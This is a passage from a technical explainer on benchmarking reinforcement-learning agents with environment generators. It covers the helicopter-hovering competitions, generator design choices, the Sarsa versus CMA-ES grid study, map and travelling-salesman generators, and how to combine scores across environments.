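A fixed policy could keep the helicopter from crashing in every wind, but couldn't make it hover well in all of them. In the cart and pole task, one fixed policy could get the maximum score on every pole because the score was capped. The helicopter's reward has no such cap, so every metre of drift lowers the score.

### How choosing among ten policies won in 2008

In each test run, the winning agent flew one episode with each of its ten policies and then used the best one for the remaining 990. A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose the best policy loses 200 points per episode in the new wind and the other nine lose an average of 1,000 each. The agent would lose 9 × 1,000 + 200 = 9,200 points in the trials and 198,000 in the other 990 episodes, for a total of 207,200. If it used one of the nine weaker policies for all 1,000 episodes, it would lose about a million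 points on average.

The helicopter agent adapted during the test even though none of its networks changed. The rewards from the first ten episodes determined how it flew in the next 990, so a different wind could lead to a different choice, whereas the Mountain Car impostor makes no such choice. However, the helicopter agent had only ten options and could not make a better one if none of them suited the new wind.

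The method also depended on two properties of the 2008 task. All ten policies were safe to try, so the trials never caused a crash. The simulator's random disturbances were also small enough that one episode with each policy showed which was best. With larger disturbances, the agent would have needed several episodes with each policy and would have spent longer flying badly.

Six entries completed the test runs, and only the winner and one other never crashed. The other five each lost at least 100 times as many points as the winner. A team from the Complutense University of Madrid used an approach closer to ordinary learning and evolved its networks during the test. It started with a cautious policy supplied with the competition software and allowed only very small changes. The Madrid agent kept up with the winner for about the first third of the test but crashed three times and finished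 fourth. It did far more of its learning during the test than the winner did, and lost points as a result.

After the competition, the winning team showed that learning more during the test could help. They built an agent that recorded its own flight and used the data to estimate a model of the helicopter in the current wind. The agent could then evolve a new policy inside the model, where crashes carried no penalty. The model's linear equations came from earlier helicopter research, so the agent only had to estimate the coefficients.

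The team compared this approach with the competition winner on 100 test environments that the organisers had since released. An agent that built its model from a single episode did worse than the winner, because noise in the data sometimes made the model inaccurate. But an agent that updated its model after every episode, until its policy did at least as well as the model predicted, beat the winner by a statistically significant margin. Much of this success came from the equations, which were written by experts who already knew how a hovering helicopter moves. The team hadn't managed to learn a good enough model in time for the competition.

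### Why the 2008 methods failed in 2009

The 2009 competition kept the evaluation framework but changed the events, as Whiteson, Tanner and White (2010), in *The Reinforcement Learning Competitions*, report. In the helicopter event, the wind now varied during each flight. Its velocity at time t, in seconds, was

w(t) = amp · sin(freq · t + phase) + center.

The generator drew amp uniformly from −5 to 5, freq from 0 to 20π, phase from 0 to 2π and center from 0 to 5. At the highest frequency, the wind went through ten cycles a second, one for every decision the agent made. The organisers again kept these details secret until after the event.

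The team tested its 2008 methods on the ten new training environments, with eight runs in each. To simulate an unfamiliar wind, the team didn't let the agent use the policy that had evolved in the environment it was facing. The method of trying ready-made policies, which had won in 2008, now crashed in about 10% of runs because some policies were no longer safe outside their own environment. When it didn't crash, it performed well, losing an average of 216 points per episode.

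The model-building agent, by contrast, didn't crash in any of the 80 runs, but it lost 448 points per episode. Its equations had no term for a changing wind. This hadn't mattered in 2008, because a steady wind pushes a hovering helicopter with nearly constant force, which the model's coefficients could account for. The team didn't know how the wind now varied, and tried several other forms of the model without finding a better one.

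For the competition, the team combined the two methods. Their hybrid agent first flew one episode with each of two ready-made policies that had never crashed in the other training environments. It used the data from these flights to build a model, evolved three new policies in that model and flew one episode with each. Then it kept the best of the five policies.

The hybrid also had a safeguard. If the helicopter's position, velocity or rotation went outside narrow limits, the agent switched to a fallback policy that had evolved without wind and had never crashed in training. It then discarded the policy that had exceeded the limits and evolved a replacement. In another 80 training runs, the hybrid did significantly better than the ready-made policies alone, and the safeguard prevented one crash.

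The competition consisted of 20 test runs of 1,000 episodes each. Three entries finished, one of them with losses several orders of magnitude larger than the hybrid's. An updated agent from Madrid was the only serious rival, and over the first 19 runs it lost 85% more points than the hybrid. In the third episode of the twentieth run, the hybrid was trying one of its newly evolved policies when the helicopter became unstable. The hybrid detected this and switched to the fallback policy, which couldn't recover control. The helicopter crashed, and the penalty put the hybrid in second place.

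The crash penalty was so large that one episode out of 20,000 could reverse the result. An agent losing 216 points per episode would lose about 4.3 million points over 20 crash-free runs, while a single crash at the very start of an episode would lose it about 10 million. The hybrid was the best agent in 19 of the 20 runs, so it would have come first if agents had been ranked by runs won. It came second on total reward, which is reasonable if a crash really is as bad as the penalty implies.

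### Was the hybrid unlucky?

The team reran its agents on the competition environments and reported crashes in 1% of runs for the hybrid and 2.67% for the ready-made policies. These rates match three and eight crashes in 300 runs, but the team describes this experiment as having only 60 runs per method, which could not produce a rate of 1%. The true rates are uncertain in either case because the estimates are based on so few crashes.

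With a crash rate of 1%, the probability of at least one crash in 20 runs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The hybrid was therefore somewhat unlucky, but not extremely so. The table gives this probability for other crash rates and numbers of runs, assuming independent runs.

| Crash rate per run | At least one crash in 20 runs | In 80 runs | In 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 33% | 78% |
| 1% | 18% | 55% | 95% |
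| 2.67% | 42% | 89% | over 99% |
| 10% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

Twenty runs will usually include a crash if an agent crashes one time in ten, but not if it crashes one time in a hundred. In informal experiments before the competition, the team had seen the evolved policies crash about 0.5% of the time. An agent with that crash rate has a 67% chance of finishing 80 runs without a crash, so the model-building agent's clean record in the 80 training runs was weak evidence that it was safe.

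The crash was partly bad luck, but it also exposed a design mistake. The team found that the agent had detected danger well before the crash, so they suspected the fallback policy, which had evolved to hover accurately in still air, not to recover a helicopter already in trouble. They replaced it with the cautious policy from the competition software, which hovers poorly but is very hard to crash. The new version didn't crash in any of 300 runs across 100 test environments, and its average score roughly matched that of the Madrid winner.

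The team had chosen the first fallback because it scored better in training and seemed just as safe. But the ten training environments were misleadingly easy, and more practice on the same ten wind conditions would not have revealed the problem. The few samples a designer receives under a secret protocol may not include the rare dangerous conditions.

It's less clear how good the winning agent was. The Madrid team shared its code, but the agent's behaviour also depended on network weights from an improvised training process that nobody could reproduce. The only evidence of its reliability is therefore the 20 competition runs. It didn't crash in any of them, including the one in which the hybrid crashed, but an agent with a crash rate of 5% would have a 36% chance of finishing 20 runs without a crash. The hybrid's crash rate in the reruns suggests that the Madrid agent's win was not a fluke,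 but the evidence doesn't show much more than that.

The small number of test runs also affects which agent an entrant should submit. The team pointed out that a cautious agent with a lower expected score may be more likely to win than a better but more erratic one. A risky agent can also be a good choice. An agent that hovers more accurately than any rival but crashes in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of completing a 20-run competition without crashing. The best choice therefore depends on the number of test runs, which is unrelated to how well the agent would fly a helicopter.

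### Varying the whole helicopter

Both competition versions had a weakness as tests of exploration, because an entrant could find a policy that was safe in every wind and use it to collect data before trying anything more ambitious. The team therefore created a third version, fully generalized helicopter hovering, in which no single policy was reliably safe. Its generator varied 12 parameters of the helicopter's own dynamics, with no wind. These parameters determine how the helicopter responds to the controls and how quickly its movements die away.

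The generator drew each parameter from a normal distribution centred on its default value d, with a standard deviation of σ times d, so σ alone controlled how much the helicopters differed. With σ = 0.3 and a default value of 10, for example, about two thirds of the draws would be between 7 and 13.

The agent still needed an initial policy to collect data for its model, and that policy now had to survive on as many different helicopters as possible. To find one, the team evolved candidate policies and tested each on newly drawn helicopters. When σ was below 0.2, one episode per candidate was enough. At 0.3, one episode was a poor guide to how a candidate would perform on other helicopters, and the search needed at least five per candidate to reach good performance.

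Giving every policy the same number of episodes wastes many episodes on policies that are obviously bad. The team used selection races, which keep a confidence interval around each policy's average score. The search had to choose 20 parents from each generation of 50 policies. It stopped testing a policy once its interval put it clearly inside or outside the best 20, and used the remaining episodes to test the doubtful cases, up to ten each. This found better policies than a fixed five episodes per policy for the same amount of simulation.

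The team then ran the complete agent on 100 new helicopters, using initial policies from each kind of search. Agents that started with policies from selection races did significantly better than those that started with policies evolved only on the default helicopter. Policies from the fixed five-episode search were barely better than the default ones. The difference between selection races and the five-episode search was not significant at the 5% level, even with 100 runs, because a few crashes made the scores so variable.

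In this version the designers knew the full distribution, as in the open protocol, but the agent still had to discover which helicopter it was flying. The team also chose σ after trying several values, looking for one at which a single test episode was no longer enough. The experiment shows that selection races help when helicopters differ this much, but it provides no evidence that real helicopters vary to the same degree.

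## How is a generator designed?

The helicopter team chose which 12 parameters to vary and how widely, without data on how real helicopters differ. Anyone who builds a generator makes similar choices, and a score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what they were.

### Choosing what varies

The designer starts with the target distribution. In their 2009 proposal, Whiteson and colleagues wrote that generators "explicitly encode variations in the environment to which the learner should be robust", so the designer has to list those variations before writing the program. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) targeted the range of spaces that a wheeled robot might have to cross in industry or services, so they varied the arrangement of walls and obstacles.

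A researcher may instead want to know which algorithms suit which problems, as Kalyanakrishnan and Stone did in *Characterizing reinforcement learning methods through parameterized learning problems* (2011). They surveyed 25 published applications, from backgammon to epilepsy treatment. In 16 of these the agent couldn't observe the full state, and in 15 the states were continuous, so the agent couldn't store a separate estimate for each state. They built their generator around these two difficulties.

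Next comes the choice of properties. For a delivery robot, the designer could vary:

- the dynamics, such as the friction of the floor
- the observations, such as the error of a distance sensor
- the rewards, such as the penalty for a late delivery
- the starting state, such as the robot's position
- the layout, such as the placement of walls.

In a Markov decision process, friction affects the transition function T, the penalty affects the reward function R, and the starting position affects the initial-state distribution p. Moving a wall usually changes T as well, because a step that used to succeed now ends in a collision.

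Each added parameter makes the results harder to analyse. Three parameters with five values each give 125 combinations to test, while 12 parameters give about 244 million. Designers who use many parameters therefore sample combinations at random and can no longer see what each parameter does by itself.

### Setting ranges and probabilities

Ideally, researchers would base the ranges on measurements of the target, but they often choose them by judgement. Packer and colleagues set theirs by hand so that a policy trained on the default values would struggle in the random range and fail in the extreme one. Such a benchmark can show whether another training method does better, but the default policy fails in it partly because of how they chose the ranges.

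The probability of each combination of parameter values also matters. Packer and colleagues note that a very light, long pole is harder to balance. If real poles get heavier as they get longer, a generator that draws length and mass independently will produce difficult poles that rarely exist outside the simulator.

Some limits come from the machine or the software. Jestel and colleagues' robot measures 0.32 by 0.24 metres, and their maps are squares with sides of 10 to 20 metres and passages at least 0.5 metres wide. They raised the minimum width to 0.55 and 0.7 metres for two of their four map types because a route planner used in a later experiment needed enough free cells on its grid. The planner's limits therefore affected the test distribution.

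### Making sure that instances can be solved

An unsolvable instance lowers every agent's score. If a tenth of the mazes in a test have no route to the goal, even a perfect agent reaches the goal in only 90% of them, and a reader may blame the agent for the other 10%.

One way to ensure that every generated problem can be solved is to start from a solved instance and work backwards. *Jumanji* (Bonnet, Luo and colleagues, 2023) is a library of 22 environments, mostly involving packing, routing and puzzles. Its Rubik's cube generator applies random turns to a solved cube, so reversing the turns always solves it. Its bin-packing generator cuts a full container into boxes, so the boxes can always fill the container again.

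Other generators follow rules that guarantee a solution. Jestel and colleagues use Prim's algorithm for their mazes. The algorithm starts with one cell and repeatedly opens a wall between a connected cell and an unconnected one until all the cells are connected. Exactly one route then joins any two cells. The program can remove more walls to create loops, and every cell stays reachable.

When no such rule is available, the designer can generate instances freely and discard the bad ones. *Few-shots Parallel Algorithm Portfolio Construction via Co-evolution* (2020), a paper on optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, did this with delivery-routing problems. Of 500 generated instances, it kept the 233 for which a solver found feasible solutions.

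Discarding instances that fail the solver check restricts the original distribution to those that pass. In routing, tight delivery times are more likely to make an instance infeasible, so the remaining instances will tend to have looser schedules than the original ranges suggest. If the solver sometimes misses a solution, the check will also remove some hard but feasible instances. A report should therefore give the rejection rate as well as the ranges.

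Solvability is harder to check when the generator varies physical constants. The length of a short pole, for example, is not enough to tell whether an agent can balance it. The tester could train a separate agent on that one pole. Success would prove that the instance is solvable, but failure could mean either that the pole is impossible to balance or that the training was inadequate.

### Controlling difficulty

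A solvable test doesn't help compare agents if all of them succeed or all of them fail. Bonnet and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on Rubik's cubes with different numbers of random turns. It solved 98.7% of cubes after three turns, 83.8% after five, 21.3% after seven and none after nine. Cubes with five to seven turns are therefore the useful ones for comparing agents of roughly this ability.

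The number of turns is only a rough measure of difficulty. Random turns can cancel each other out, so a cube scrambled with seven turns may need fewer than seven moves to solve. Difficulty also depends on the cube's size. On cubes with four squares along each edge instead of three, the agent solved 82.9% of cubes after three turns and none after five.

Games offer similar controls. *Rogue-Gym* (2019), based on a dungeon-exploration game, lets researchers change the size of the dungeon and whether it contains enemies.

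### Dividing the instances and recording the seeds

Irpan and Song describe drawing three sets of instances from the same distribution, for training, validation and testing. The designer can use the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate, and keep the test set unused until the end. With procedurally generated levels, creating the three sets only requires different seeds. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used separate training and test levels because researchers had usually trained and tested agents on the same environments.

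A random train-test split tests whether the agent copes with new draws from the training distribution. To test extrapolation or combinatorial interpolation, the designer must exclude a region of parameter space from the training set.

Jestel and colleagues generated new training maps every million steps. For the final test, they generated 1,000 maps of each type from a fixed seed and ran every policy on the same maps, so that no policy could do better just because it got easier maps.

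The environment and the agent should have separate seeds. If they share one stream of random numbers, an agent that draws one extra number while exploring will change every later map. In Kalyanakrishnan and Stone's design, a main seed can generate further seeds for the learning problem and the learning method.

A seed identifies an instance only while the program stays the same. Jumanji environments therefore have version numbers in their names, such as "Snake-v1", and the developers increase the number after any significant change. To reproduce an instance, another researcher needs the seed, the generator's settings and the software version.

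### The principle of unchanged optimality

Irpan and Song propose that a set of variations is suitable for evaluating a fixed policy only if some single policy is optimal in every training and test instance. They call this the principle of unchanged optimality. They compare it to image classification, where brightening a photograph of a dog doesn't change the correct label, so one classifier can be right about both versions. A change in gravity that the agent cannot observe breaks the principle.

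The table applies the principle to small examples, for a robot whose policy has no memory.

| What varies | Example | Can one policy be optimal in every instance? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The robot starts in a different corner | Yes, if it observes its position |
| Appearance | The walls have a different colour | Yes, if the colours hide nothing it needs |
| Layout | The walls are in different places | Yes, if it sees the whole map, but often not if it sees only nearby walls |
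| Dynamics | The floor is dry or slippery | Usually not, unless it observes the friction |
| Observations | A sensor swaps left and right in some instances | No, if the same reading calls for opposite turns |
| Rewards | The goal is in one of several unmarked rooms | No, unless it is told which room |

The examples with a "no" require information that the agent lacks, but history can sometimes supply it. Agents for Atari games, for instance, commonly receive the last four frames, because a single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. History helps less when the robot has to search for the information. If the goal is in an unmarked room, a robot with memory can avoid searching the same room twice, but it will still take longer on average than a robot that knows the room from the start.

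The principle applies to fixed policies, but not to every use of a generator. The generators in the 2011 tile-coding experiment sometimes inverted the numbers the agents received, which breaks the principle. This was fair because the agents learned for 70,000 steps in each environment and had time to discover what the numbers meant.

Irpan and Song accept that breaking the principle may be fine in practice if the goal is a robust policy. Their objection is mainly theoretical. With a few training instances, a large network may learn a separate solution for each. As more instances are added, training moves the policy towards a compromise that may not be optimal in any of them, so an analysis that assumes a shared optimum no longer applies.

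A tester needs to know the highest possible score to judge an agent's result. In the earlier example of two instances that call for opposite actions, an uninformed policy can average at most 0.5, which looks poor next to an informed policy's 1. Following the principle removes this ambiguity.

### A worked design: Kalyanakrishnan and Stone's grid

Kalyanakrishnan and Stone's task takes place on a square grid with s cells along each side. The agent starts in a random cell and chooses to move north or east, but with probability p it moves in the other of these two directions. The episode ends when the agent reaches the northern or eastern edge, which takes at most 2s − 3 moves (17 when s = 10).

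The generator assigns each cell a fixed reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent collects the rewards of the cells it enters, so it has to learn which routes pass through high-reward cells. Every instance is solvable in the sense that the agent always reaches an edge, and dynamic programming gives the exact value of the best policy.

Such a small task would be easy for an agent that stored a separate estimate for each cell. The generator makes it harder by introducing errors in the observations and limiting what the agent can represent. It has five parameters in total:

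| Parameter | What it controls | Part of | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Side of the grid | Task | 2 or more |
| p | Chance of moving in the wrong direction | Task | 0 to just under 0.5 |
| σ | Size of the observation error | Link between task and agent | 0 or more |
| χ | Number of tiles per non-final cell | Agent | Above 0, up to 1 |
| w | Width of each tile | Agent | Odd numbers from 1 to 2s − 3 |

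The limit on p makes sense because at 0.5 the two actions would have the same effect.

To produce observation errors, the generator draws a horizontal and a vertical offset from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and rounds them to whole numbers. These offsets stay fixed for the whole learning run. At each step, the agent observes a random cell in the rectangle between its true position and the offset position. If the offsets are two cells west and one cell north, it may observe any of six cells. The error is always towards the same side, which in informal trials harmed learning more than errors that averaged zero.

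The last two parameters describe the function approximator, the part of the agent that turns an observation into a number for each action. The approximator is a version of tile coding in which the generator places square tiles at random instead of in regular grids, and each tile has one weight per action. Expressiveness, χ, is the number of tiles divided by the number of cells where the agent can still move. A grid with a side of 10 has 81 such cells, so χ = 1 gives 81 tiles and χ = 0.4 gives about 32. With few tiles, the agent can't adjust its behaviour in each cell separately. With wider tiles, experience in one cell affects more of its neighbours.

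Strictly speaking, only s, p and the random rewards are environment parameters, while σ affects what the agent observes. A designer free to build the whole agent could use more tiles, but Kalyanakrishnan and Stone gave every agent the same tiles so that differences in score would come from how the agents adjusted the weights.

### How Sarsa and CMA-ES learn

They compared several algorithms and chose one from each of two families for the main experiments. Sarsa, the algorithm from the tile-coding experiment, updates its estimates after every move. In its simplest form, the update is

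Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + Q(s′, a′) ],

where Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward after taking action a in state s (here a cell, not the side of the grid), r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the estimate is 6, the move earns 0.8, and the estimate for the next action is 7.2. The new target is 8, so with α = 0.5 the estimate rises to 7. Part of the target is itself an estimate, so errors in one cell can spread to others.

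CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) searches for good weights without estimating values. It draws many complete sets of weights from a normal distribution, plays several episodes with each set and compares their average rewards. It then shifts the distribution towards the best sets and records which weights tend to change together. In one experiment, the best settings for 50,000 episodes were 24 rounds of 34 policies, with 61 episodes per policy.

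Sarsa gets more information from each episode because it learns from every move, but CMA-ES only needs the tiles to represent which move is best. If north is the right move, the weights CMA-ES finds only have to produce a larger number for north than for east, so 2 and 1 work as well as accurate values such as 9.1 and 9.0. A small set of tiles may therefore be able to represent a good policy even when it can't represent the values accurately.

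### Where the winner changes

Kalyanakrishnan and Stone searched automatically for each algorithm's best settings at each combination of problem parameters, so that they wouldn't mistake a badly tuned algorithm for a bad one. They then ran at least 1,000 new learning trials with different seeds and measured each final policy over 1,000 episodes on the grid where it had learned. Rewards during learning don't count and the policy isn't tested on a new instance, so this is neither an online adaptation test nor a zero-shot test.

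They also rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and an optimal policy got 1:

score = (V − V_random) / (V_optimal − V_random),

where V is the average total reward of the learned policy. If a random policy earns 8, an optimal one earns 12 and the learned one earns 11, the score is 0.75. This makes grids of different sizes comparable. But V_optimal belongs to a policy that sees the true state and has no limit on its representation. With observation errors or few tiles, a score of 1 may be impossible.

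The main comparison varied χ on a grid with a side of 10, p = 0.2, tiles five cells wide and no observation error. After 50,000 training episodes, Sarsa beat CMA-ES at χ = 0.7 and above but lost to it at χ = 0.5 and below. Sarsa's performance reached almost 0.9 at χ = 1. At χ = 0.4, it levelled off near 0.7 and CMA-ES overtook it. CMA-ES also got worse as tiles became scarcer, but more slowly.

A single environment could not have revealed this crossover, because Sarsa did better at χ = 1 but worse at χ = 0.4. Two familiar benchmarks might have shown different winners, but they would probably have differed in many ways, so the cause would have been unclear. Here the researchers changed only the number of tiles.

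A generator can also fail to reveal the crossover if it varies the wrong property. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone tried three grid sizes with three values of p while giving the agent a separate tile for each cell, and Sarsa won in all nine cases. Averaging over all values of χ would also have hidden the crossover, because the result would have been a single overall winner that depended on how often the generator produced agents with few tiles.

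The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 are specific to this experiment. In another instance, with χ = 0.5, Sarsa was ahead up to 25,000 episodes and CMA-ES was ahead from 50,000. In related tests, Sarsa did worse with tiles five cells wide than with tiles one or nine cells wide, and Kalyanakrishnan and Stone couldn't fully explain why. They report that the general pattern held for other tile widths and observation errors, but that the exact crossover point could move.

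Both algorithms also used the best settings found for each problem, so the results don't show which is better without such a search. One search and evaluation took an hour or two on about 200 processors, even though the grid was tiny. The task leaves out some common difficulties, since it has only two actions and random starting cells make exploration easy.

The comparison led Kalyanakrishnan and Stone to try a hybrid method, which ran Sarsa for the first 2,500 episodes and then used its weights as the starting point for CMA-ES. The hybrid matched or outperformed CMA-ES alone across the combinations of observation error and expressiveness they tested.

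### Three ways to produce instances

The grid is partly a random Markov decision process (MDP), in which the program generates parts of the MDP at random. A fully random version might have 100 states and two actions. For each state and action, the program would pick three possible next states, random probabilities for reaching them and a random reward. Dynamic programming can then find the optimal policy exactly, so the tester knows how far each agent falls short of it.

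In a fully random process, states with nearby numbers have nothing in common, so an agent can't use what it learned in state 41 to act in state 42. This makes the process a poor test of function approximation. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone avoided this problem by randomising only the rewards. Neighbouring cells on their grid lead to many of the same later cells, so they have similar values and an agent benefits from generalising between them.

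One method keeps a familiar simulator, like the cart and pole, and samples physical constants such as mass and friction. Another generates maps from rules, which varies the layout of the world. The games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) are a well-known example of the second method.

| | Random decision process | Sampled constants | Rule-based maps |
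|---|---|---|---|
| What the program draws | Transitions, rewards or both | Masses, lengths, friction | Walls, obstacles, objects |
| Best possible score | Exact for small cases | Usually unknown | Often clear, such as reaching every goal |
| Meaning of interpolation | Clear for size or randomness, not for individual draws | Clear | Clear for settings such as corridor width, not for seeds |
| Main weakness | May resemble no real task | Every instance has the same basic structure | The rules may leave out layouts that occur in the target |

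### How the choice of map generator changes a robot's policy

Two map generators can both guarantee a route to the goal and still teach a robot very different behaviour. Jestel and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that receives laser distance readings, its own speed, and the direction and distance to the goal. They used four generators:

- **Sparse** maps have separate obstacles scattered over an open space.
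- **Maze** maps have corridors that meet at right angles.
- **Graph** maps connect random points by passages that meet at irregular angles.
- **WFC** maps use Wave Function Collapse, an algorithm that assembles tiles according to rules about which tiles may be neighbours. Its four sets of rules produce scattered obstacles, labyrinths, warehouses and caverns.

Jestel and colleagues trained one specialist policy on each generator and a combined policy on all four. They trained each policy for 100 million steps and repeated the training with three seeds. The table shows the percentage of test maps on which each policy reached the goal.

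| Test maps | Sparse specialist | Maze specialist | Graph specialist | WFC specialist | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 84.6 | 93.6 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Maze | 3.3 | 75.1 | 50.9 | 58.9 | 76.7 |
| Graph | 49.6 | 65.5 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 97.0 |
| WFC | 50.5 | 41.9 | 80.4 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Average of all four | 50.7 | 66.8 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 91.5 |

The agent trained on sparse maps almost always failed in mazes. It had learned to drive straight at the goal, and in mazes it hit a wall 96.7% of the time. The agent trained on mazes reached the goal on 84.6% of sparse maps. It more often ran out of time. In open spaces it tended to overshoot the goal and circle it, because it had learned speeds that worked in corridors.

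With the same total amount of training, the combined policy came within 0.4 percentage points of each specialist on that specialist's own maps, or beat it, so training on varied maps reduced performance very little. But its mean of 91.5% doesn't show that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of map, because it had trained on all four kinds in the test. Each specialist's mean includes three kinds that it had not trained on. A stronger test would have been to train a policy on three generators and test it on the fourth.

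Mazes were the hardest maps for every policy except the maze specialist. The laser can't detect what is behind walls, so two junctions may look alike but require different turns, which breaks the principle of unchanged optimality. In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues trained policies on all four generators with a reward for progress along a planned route. A policy that didn't observe the route solved 70.3% of mazes. Giving the policy a memory raised this to 81.0%, and showing it the directions of the next 2.5 metres of the route raised it to 98.8%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from missing information rather than from steering through corridors.

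But the planned route also makes the task much easier. A simple, non-learning controller that followed it at 1 metre per second reached the goal on 96.8% of all maps. At 2 metres per second it reached the goal on only 24.9%, because it couldn't slow down for tight passages. The learned policies with route information could drive at up to 3 metres per second and reached the goal on more than 98% of maps. With the route available, the test mainly measures how well an agent controls its speed.

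Jestel and colleagues also tried some policies on a real robot. The combined policy crossed an arena with tables, traffic cones and footballs, which it had never seen in training. In a maze-like layout, it drove into the same dead end twice and failed, while a policy with memory escaped and reached the goal. The arena result is encouraging, but there were too few runs to estimate a success rate.

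### One travelling-salesman generator against four

Bonnet and colleagues evaluated both of their policies on a kind of instance that neither had seen in training, which is closer to the test missing from the navigation study. The task was to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities (the travelling-salesman problem). In Jumanji, "generator" has a narrower meaning than in the 2009 proposal. It is the component that produces the starting state, here the positions of the cities, while the rules of the environment stay the same. Since the agent sees all the positions, a single policy could in principle be optimal for every instance.

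The first agent trained on cities scattered uniformly over a square. The second trained on a mixture of the same uniform generator and three others, which gathered cities into a cluster, pushed them towards a line or pushed them away from a central point. Both agents used the same algorithm and network and trained for 300 million steps.

The test used real data from chip design, where the "cities" are points on a circuit. Bonnet and colleagues drew ten random sets of 50 points from each of 102 large instances, which gave 1,020 test problems. The agent trained on one generator produced tours with an average length of 6.090, while the agent trained on four averaged 5.815, about 4.5% shorter. The two agents did not differ significantly on uniformly scattered cities, so the extra variety again did not measurably worsen performance.

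This is better evidence that varied training helps with unfamiliar instances, but it comes from a single source of test data. The experiment also doesn't show whether variety in general helped or whether one of the three added generators happened to resemble circuits. Removing one generator at a time would help answer this. The training problems have 50 cities according to the main text but 20 according to the appendix. If the appendix is right, both agents were tested on problems more than twice as large as those they had trained on, and some of the improvement may come from handling larger problems better.

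## How should scores from many environments be combined?

Jestel and colleagues could average their robot's results over four kinds of map because every result was a percentage of goals reached. Many sets of environments have no common unit, so the average depends on arbitrary choices about the size of rewards. Even where the units match, an average can hide rare failures, and if it covers too few environments it may mostly reflect luck.

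### Why reward scales matter

Whiteson and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pairs of temperatures. The first pair is −32 °C and 130 °F, and the second is −10 °C and 100 °F. The plain averages of the numbers are 49 and 45, so the first pair seems warmer. After converting everything to Celsius, the averages are about 11.2 and 13.9, and the second pair is warmer. (The 2011 paper gives the converted averages as 4 and 7, which is an arithmetic slip, but the order still reverses.)

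Rewards cause the same trouble because their scale is usually arbitrary. Mountain Car gives −1 per step, but policies in that environment would rank the same with −1,000 or −0.001 per step. In an invented example, agent X scores −120 in Mountain Car and 50 in a second task, while agent Y scores −100 and 20. X has the better average, −35 against −40. If Mountain Car gave −10 per step, the same behaviour would average −575 for X and −490 for Y, so Y would have the better average.

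The usual remedy is to rescale the scores first. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) gives the general form of such a summary:

y = Σⱼ qⱼ · E[ g(Xⱼ, j) ],

where Xⱼ is the algorithm's score in environment j, g converts it to a common scale, and the weights qⱼ add up to 1. One common choice of g sets the worst possible return to 0 and the best to 1, as Kalyanakrishnan and Stone did with random and optimal policies on their grid. This requires the tester to know both limits.

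Dividing by the score of a reference agent is easier, but the choice of reference can determine which agent ranks higher. Suppose X scores 20 and 10 in two environments and Y scores 10 and 20. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% better than X. If Y is the reference instead, X looks 25% better.

The choice of weights can also decide which algorithm ranks first. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, discusses a method that treats this choice as a game against an opponent, so that no algorithm can come first merely because the weights suit it. The method makes the combined scores less precise. In the paper's experiments with 100 runs per algorithm and environment, the average confidence interval was 0.183 wide with these weights and 0.150 with equal ones, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to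 1.

A generator's distribution P sets how much each kind of environment counts, but rewards in different environments may still be on different scales. If the environments differ only in wind, a point of reward means the same thing in all of them, and Whiteson and colleagues think the average may then be the better measure. For a mixture of very different tasks, they prefer to compare agents in pairs.

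### Comparing agents in pairs

The pairwise measure is the probability that agent x outscores agent y when both face the same randomly drawn environment:

P(Sₓ > Sᵧ) = E_{θ∼P} [ P(Sₓ > Sᵧ | θ) ].

Multiplying all the rewards in one environment by a positive number affects both agents' scores equally, so it can't change which agent wins there.

The sign test checks whether this probability is above one half. The tester runs both agents in each of n environments and counts the wins. If the agents were evenly matched, x's wins would behave like heads in n tosses of a fair coin. In 100 tosses, 59 or more heads come up about 4.4% of the time and 58 or more about 6.7%, so x needs at least 59 wins in 100 environments to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Testers normally drop ties, which could leave very few environments in a task like the cart and pole, where many policies reach the maximum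 score.

Choosing the best of many agents is harder, because pairwise results can form a cycle. Suppose the agents rank A, B, C from best to worst in one environment, B, C, A in a second, and C, A, B in a third. A then beats B in two of the three environments, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Copeland's method, from voting theory, treats each trial as a voter and each agent as a candidate. It compares every pair of agents and picks the agent with the best record in these comparisons. In this example, all three agents tie.

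Whiteson and colleagues applied Copeland's method to the candidate configurations from their tile-coding experiment, which gave about 4.6 million pairs in each family of agents. For the Mountain Car and Acrobot generators, the method chose the same configuration as the average. For Puddle World it chose a different one, but the two configurations did not differ significantly in further tests.

They then merged the three generators into a union, so that a trial could use any of the three kinds of task. Within the range-adaptive family, the configuration with the highest average was now significantly worse in pairwise comparison than the one that Copeland's method chose. The average probably reflected mainly performance in Mountain Car, because scores there ran to thousands of points below zero, while most Puddle World scores were in the tens.

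The result shows that the two measures can disagree about real agents. It doesn't by itself show that the average was wrong, because the pairwise measure was also the standard used to judge the two. The case against the average depends on the earlier argument that nobody chose these reward scales so that a point in Mountain Car would be worth as much as a point in Puddle World.

The pairwise measure ignores the size of each win, which is a serious weakness. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend a version called the probability of improvement, but note that it cannot distinguish a gain of 1% on every task from a gain of 100%. It is useful for checking claims that one algorithm outperforms another. Using ten runs per game on Procgen, they estimated that UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR,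 an algorithm it had supposedly improved on. Several other published improvements were only 50–70% likely.

### Average, worst-case and lower-tail scores

A tester who cares about robustness may want to know how an agent does in bad conditions, and several measures are possible:

- The **average score** is J(x), the expected score over the generator. It suits an owner who will use the agent many times and cares about the total.
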